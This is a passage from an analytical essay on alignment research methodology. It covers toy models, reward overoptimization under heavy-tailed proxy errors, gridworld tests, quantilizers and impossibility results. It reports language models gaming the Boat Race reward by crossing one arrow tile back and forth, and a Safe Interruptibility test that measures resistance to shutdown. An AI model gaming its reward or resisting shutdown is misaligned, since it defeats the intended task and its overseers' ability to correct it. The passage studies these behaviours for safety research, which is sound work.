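Researchers can test whether an assumption is responsible for a result by changing only that assumption. Sugden gives the example of George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $4,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and 50% more to buyers, but only the owners know how good their cars are. At a price of $2,000, owners offer only the cars worth less than that to them. These are worth $1,000 on average to the owners and $1,500 to buyers, so nobody buys. The same thing happens at any other price. But if owners knew as little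 as buyers, they would value an average car at $2,000 and buyers would value it at $3,000, so they would trade. Unequal information therefore prevents trade in this model.

Kwa and colleagues similarly checked their result about heavy-tailed errors by replacing the KL penalty with a simpler kind of optimization, which picks at random among all responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility still falls back to the base policy's level as the threshold rises, so the failure is not specific to KL divergence.

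Their reassuring result for light-tailed errors is more fragile. Suppose true utility $V$ has a standard normal distribution with density $\varphi$, and the error $X$ is independent and exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. This exponential error counts as light-tailed under their definition. Among responses with $V + X > t$, the density of $V$ at any value $v$ below $t$ is proportional to

$$\varphi(v)\,P(X > t-v) = \varphi(v)\,e^{v-t}.$$

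As the threshold $t$ rises, the distribution of utility among the selected outputs approaches a normal distribution with a mean of 1. However strict the selection, average utility never rises more than one standard deviation above the base policy's. With a KL penalty, average utility also approaches 1 as $\beta$ falls towards 1. At $\beta = 1$ or below, the normalizing sum $Z$ is infinite, so no optimal policy exists. The reassuring result therefore requires an error whose tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does. Kwa and colleagues make this stricter assumption in their theorem about thresholds but not in the one about KL penalties.

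These checks only compare one model with another, so someone still has to take measurements in a real system. Developers can calculate the density ratio for any response, because language models assign each response a probability, and they can estimate the tail of the reward distribution by sampling. But the theorems often depend on a related quantity that nobody can observe, such as the tail of the reward's error. Utility and error could even both have heavy tails that cancel when added together to give the reward, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

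Toy worlds are often better for choosing between explanations than for making predictions, because researchers can change one thing at a time. In Boat Race, one of the 2017 gridworlds, an agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles and is supposed to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini instead stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile. Qwen3-235B-Instruct did even worse, with a hidden score of −9 (a good score is about 45). The prompt had not explained the goal, so the model might not have known what to do.

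When the researchers told this model to complete laps, its score rose to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a related model that reasons at length, scored 48 without the instruction. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem. However, the instruction closed slightly more than half of the gap between the two models, so not knowing the task seems to explain a large part of the gap.

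Simplicity also helps researchers notice when a good result is misleading. In Safe Interruptibility, another gridworld, stepping on a certain tile can shut the agent down, and the hidden score measures whether the agent resists this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, about the maximum. Because each episode lasts at most 50 steps and the model writes out its reasoning, Çağatan and Zhao could see that it mistook the tile for an object to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the object up. Its high score is therefore not evidence that it would accept an interruption it understood.

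The experiments with quantilizers are harder to learn from. Quantilizing did somewhat worse than imitation in Video Pinball, the one task where Taylor's bound applied. But the networks learned from a limited sample of human games and only approximated a true quantilizer. Carey notes that either limitation could weaken the guarantee, so the result might reflect the implementation rather than the theory.

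Adding detail does not necessarily make a model more informative. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a simulation of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, whose ages, marital status and employment histories match real data. It is much more realistic than Schelling's grid, but probably too complicated for anyone to grasp as a whole, so they think it gives researchers less understanding.

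### Impossibility results and guarantees

A single world where a method fails, however small and artificial, refutes the claim that the method is safe in every world in a broad class $W$ that includes it. A guarantee covers only the worlds that satisfy its assumptions, so engineers have to establish that the real world is one of them. This difference can make impossibility results seem to carry over to real systems better than guarantees do.

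A very small model can be enough to disprove a general claim. Kosoy needed only two mirrored worlds with two actions each to show that no agent can avoid every trap without prior knowledge. Beirami and colleagues used a model with two possible responses to refute a formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N that researchers had treated as exact. Three groups of users with different rankings are enough to show that no set of scores can represent every population's preferences.

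But a counterexample shows only that the method can fail somewhere in $W$. It does not show that the method fails in the real world, and several impossibility results say little about real systems for this reason:

- Heavy-tailed errors can defeat any KL penalty, but real reward models may not have them.
- Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that asymptotically optimal agents almost certainly destroy or incapacitate themselves in a dangerous world. The proof concerns agents that never stop exploring, and engineers have no need to build one.
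- An agent in the mirrored worlds cannot know which action is the trap. Language models in Island Navigation already knew from text that water might be dangerous.

Impossibility results can also depend on assumptions that turn out to be false, as the 3SUM hypothesis did. Some guarantees carry over very well to real systems. The density-ratio bound for best-of-N holds for a real language model with any reward model. The rule that $n$ tests without a failure imply, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about $3/n$ holds for any network. Engineers can make the assumptions behind both guarantees true, by drawing responses from the base policy for the first and choosing test cases at random for the second. They have no procedure for making people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, as the guarantee for χPO requires, or for making a mentor's advice carry over between similar situations,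 as Plaut and colleagues' guarantee requires.

Whether a result carries over therefore depends more on whether anyone can check its assumptions or make them true than on whether it is positive or negative. The guarantees that carry over most easily are also relatively weak. The best-of-N bound is relative to a hidden cost that may be unknown, and the $3/n$ rule applies only to cases like those in the test.

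Moya and colleagues' impossibility result about faulty automatic checks applies to real training. It holds for any network because it depends only on the information the training method receives. It also shows what information is missing, which they then obtained by auditing some of the accepted answers.

Impossibility results can also help theorists find the assumptions a guarantee needs. Carey proved that if hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. With a limit on hidden benefits, quantilizers have a guarantee again. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks its mentor few questions cannot stay safe if the mentor's policy could be arbitrarily complicated, then found classes of policies for which it can. Each pair of results shows much more precisely what engineers would have to check than either result would alone.

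### When a solvable problem replaces the real one

As Sugden observes, chess was once a model of warfare but became a game that refers to nothing outside itself. Something similar can happen in alignment if researchers change a problem to make it solvable but keep its name.

Work on safe exploration began with the worry that a single mistake could do permanent damage. Theorists then assumed that the environment resets, and Safety Gym and Safe RLHF limited only the average cost. These steps were reasonable and produced a working method, but a limit on the average still permits the rare disasters that were the original concern.

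Changing what counts as one action can have a similar effect. To apply Taylor's theorem to games with many steps, Carey treats an entire policy as a single action. The theorem then applies to a quantilizer that picks a whole policy at random from the best ones. But the networks in the experiments learned to choose one move at a time, and the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting sequences of moves stay within the bound.

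Summaries can hide such substitutions by leaving out a theorem's conditions. Sugden points out that, with every condition in the model included, Schelling's claim would be that people would live in segregated areas if they lived on a checkerboard, came in exactly two colours and so on. Dropping the conditions turns this theorem into a claim about real cities, which the model doesn't prove, but readers may trust it as if it had been proved.

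Summaries can also omit qualifications to experimental results. Carey writes in the abstract of the quantilizer paper that "quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks", but plain imitation, one of those baselines, did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the three tasks.

Researchers can check whether a simplification matters by comparing tasks where it is true with tasks where it is false. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments allow this comparison for the bandit model's assumption that actions do not affect later situations. Penalizing unusual situations adds nothing for a chatbot that answers once, where the assumption is true. In the diabetes simulation, where actions do affect later situations, adding this penalty cut losses to about a third below the base policy's.
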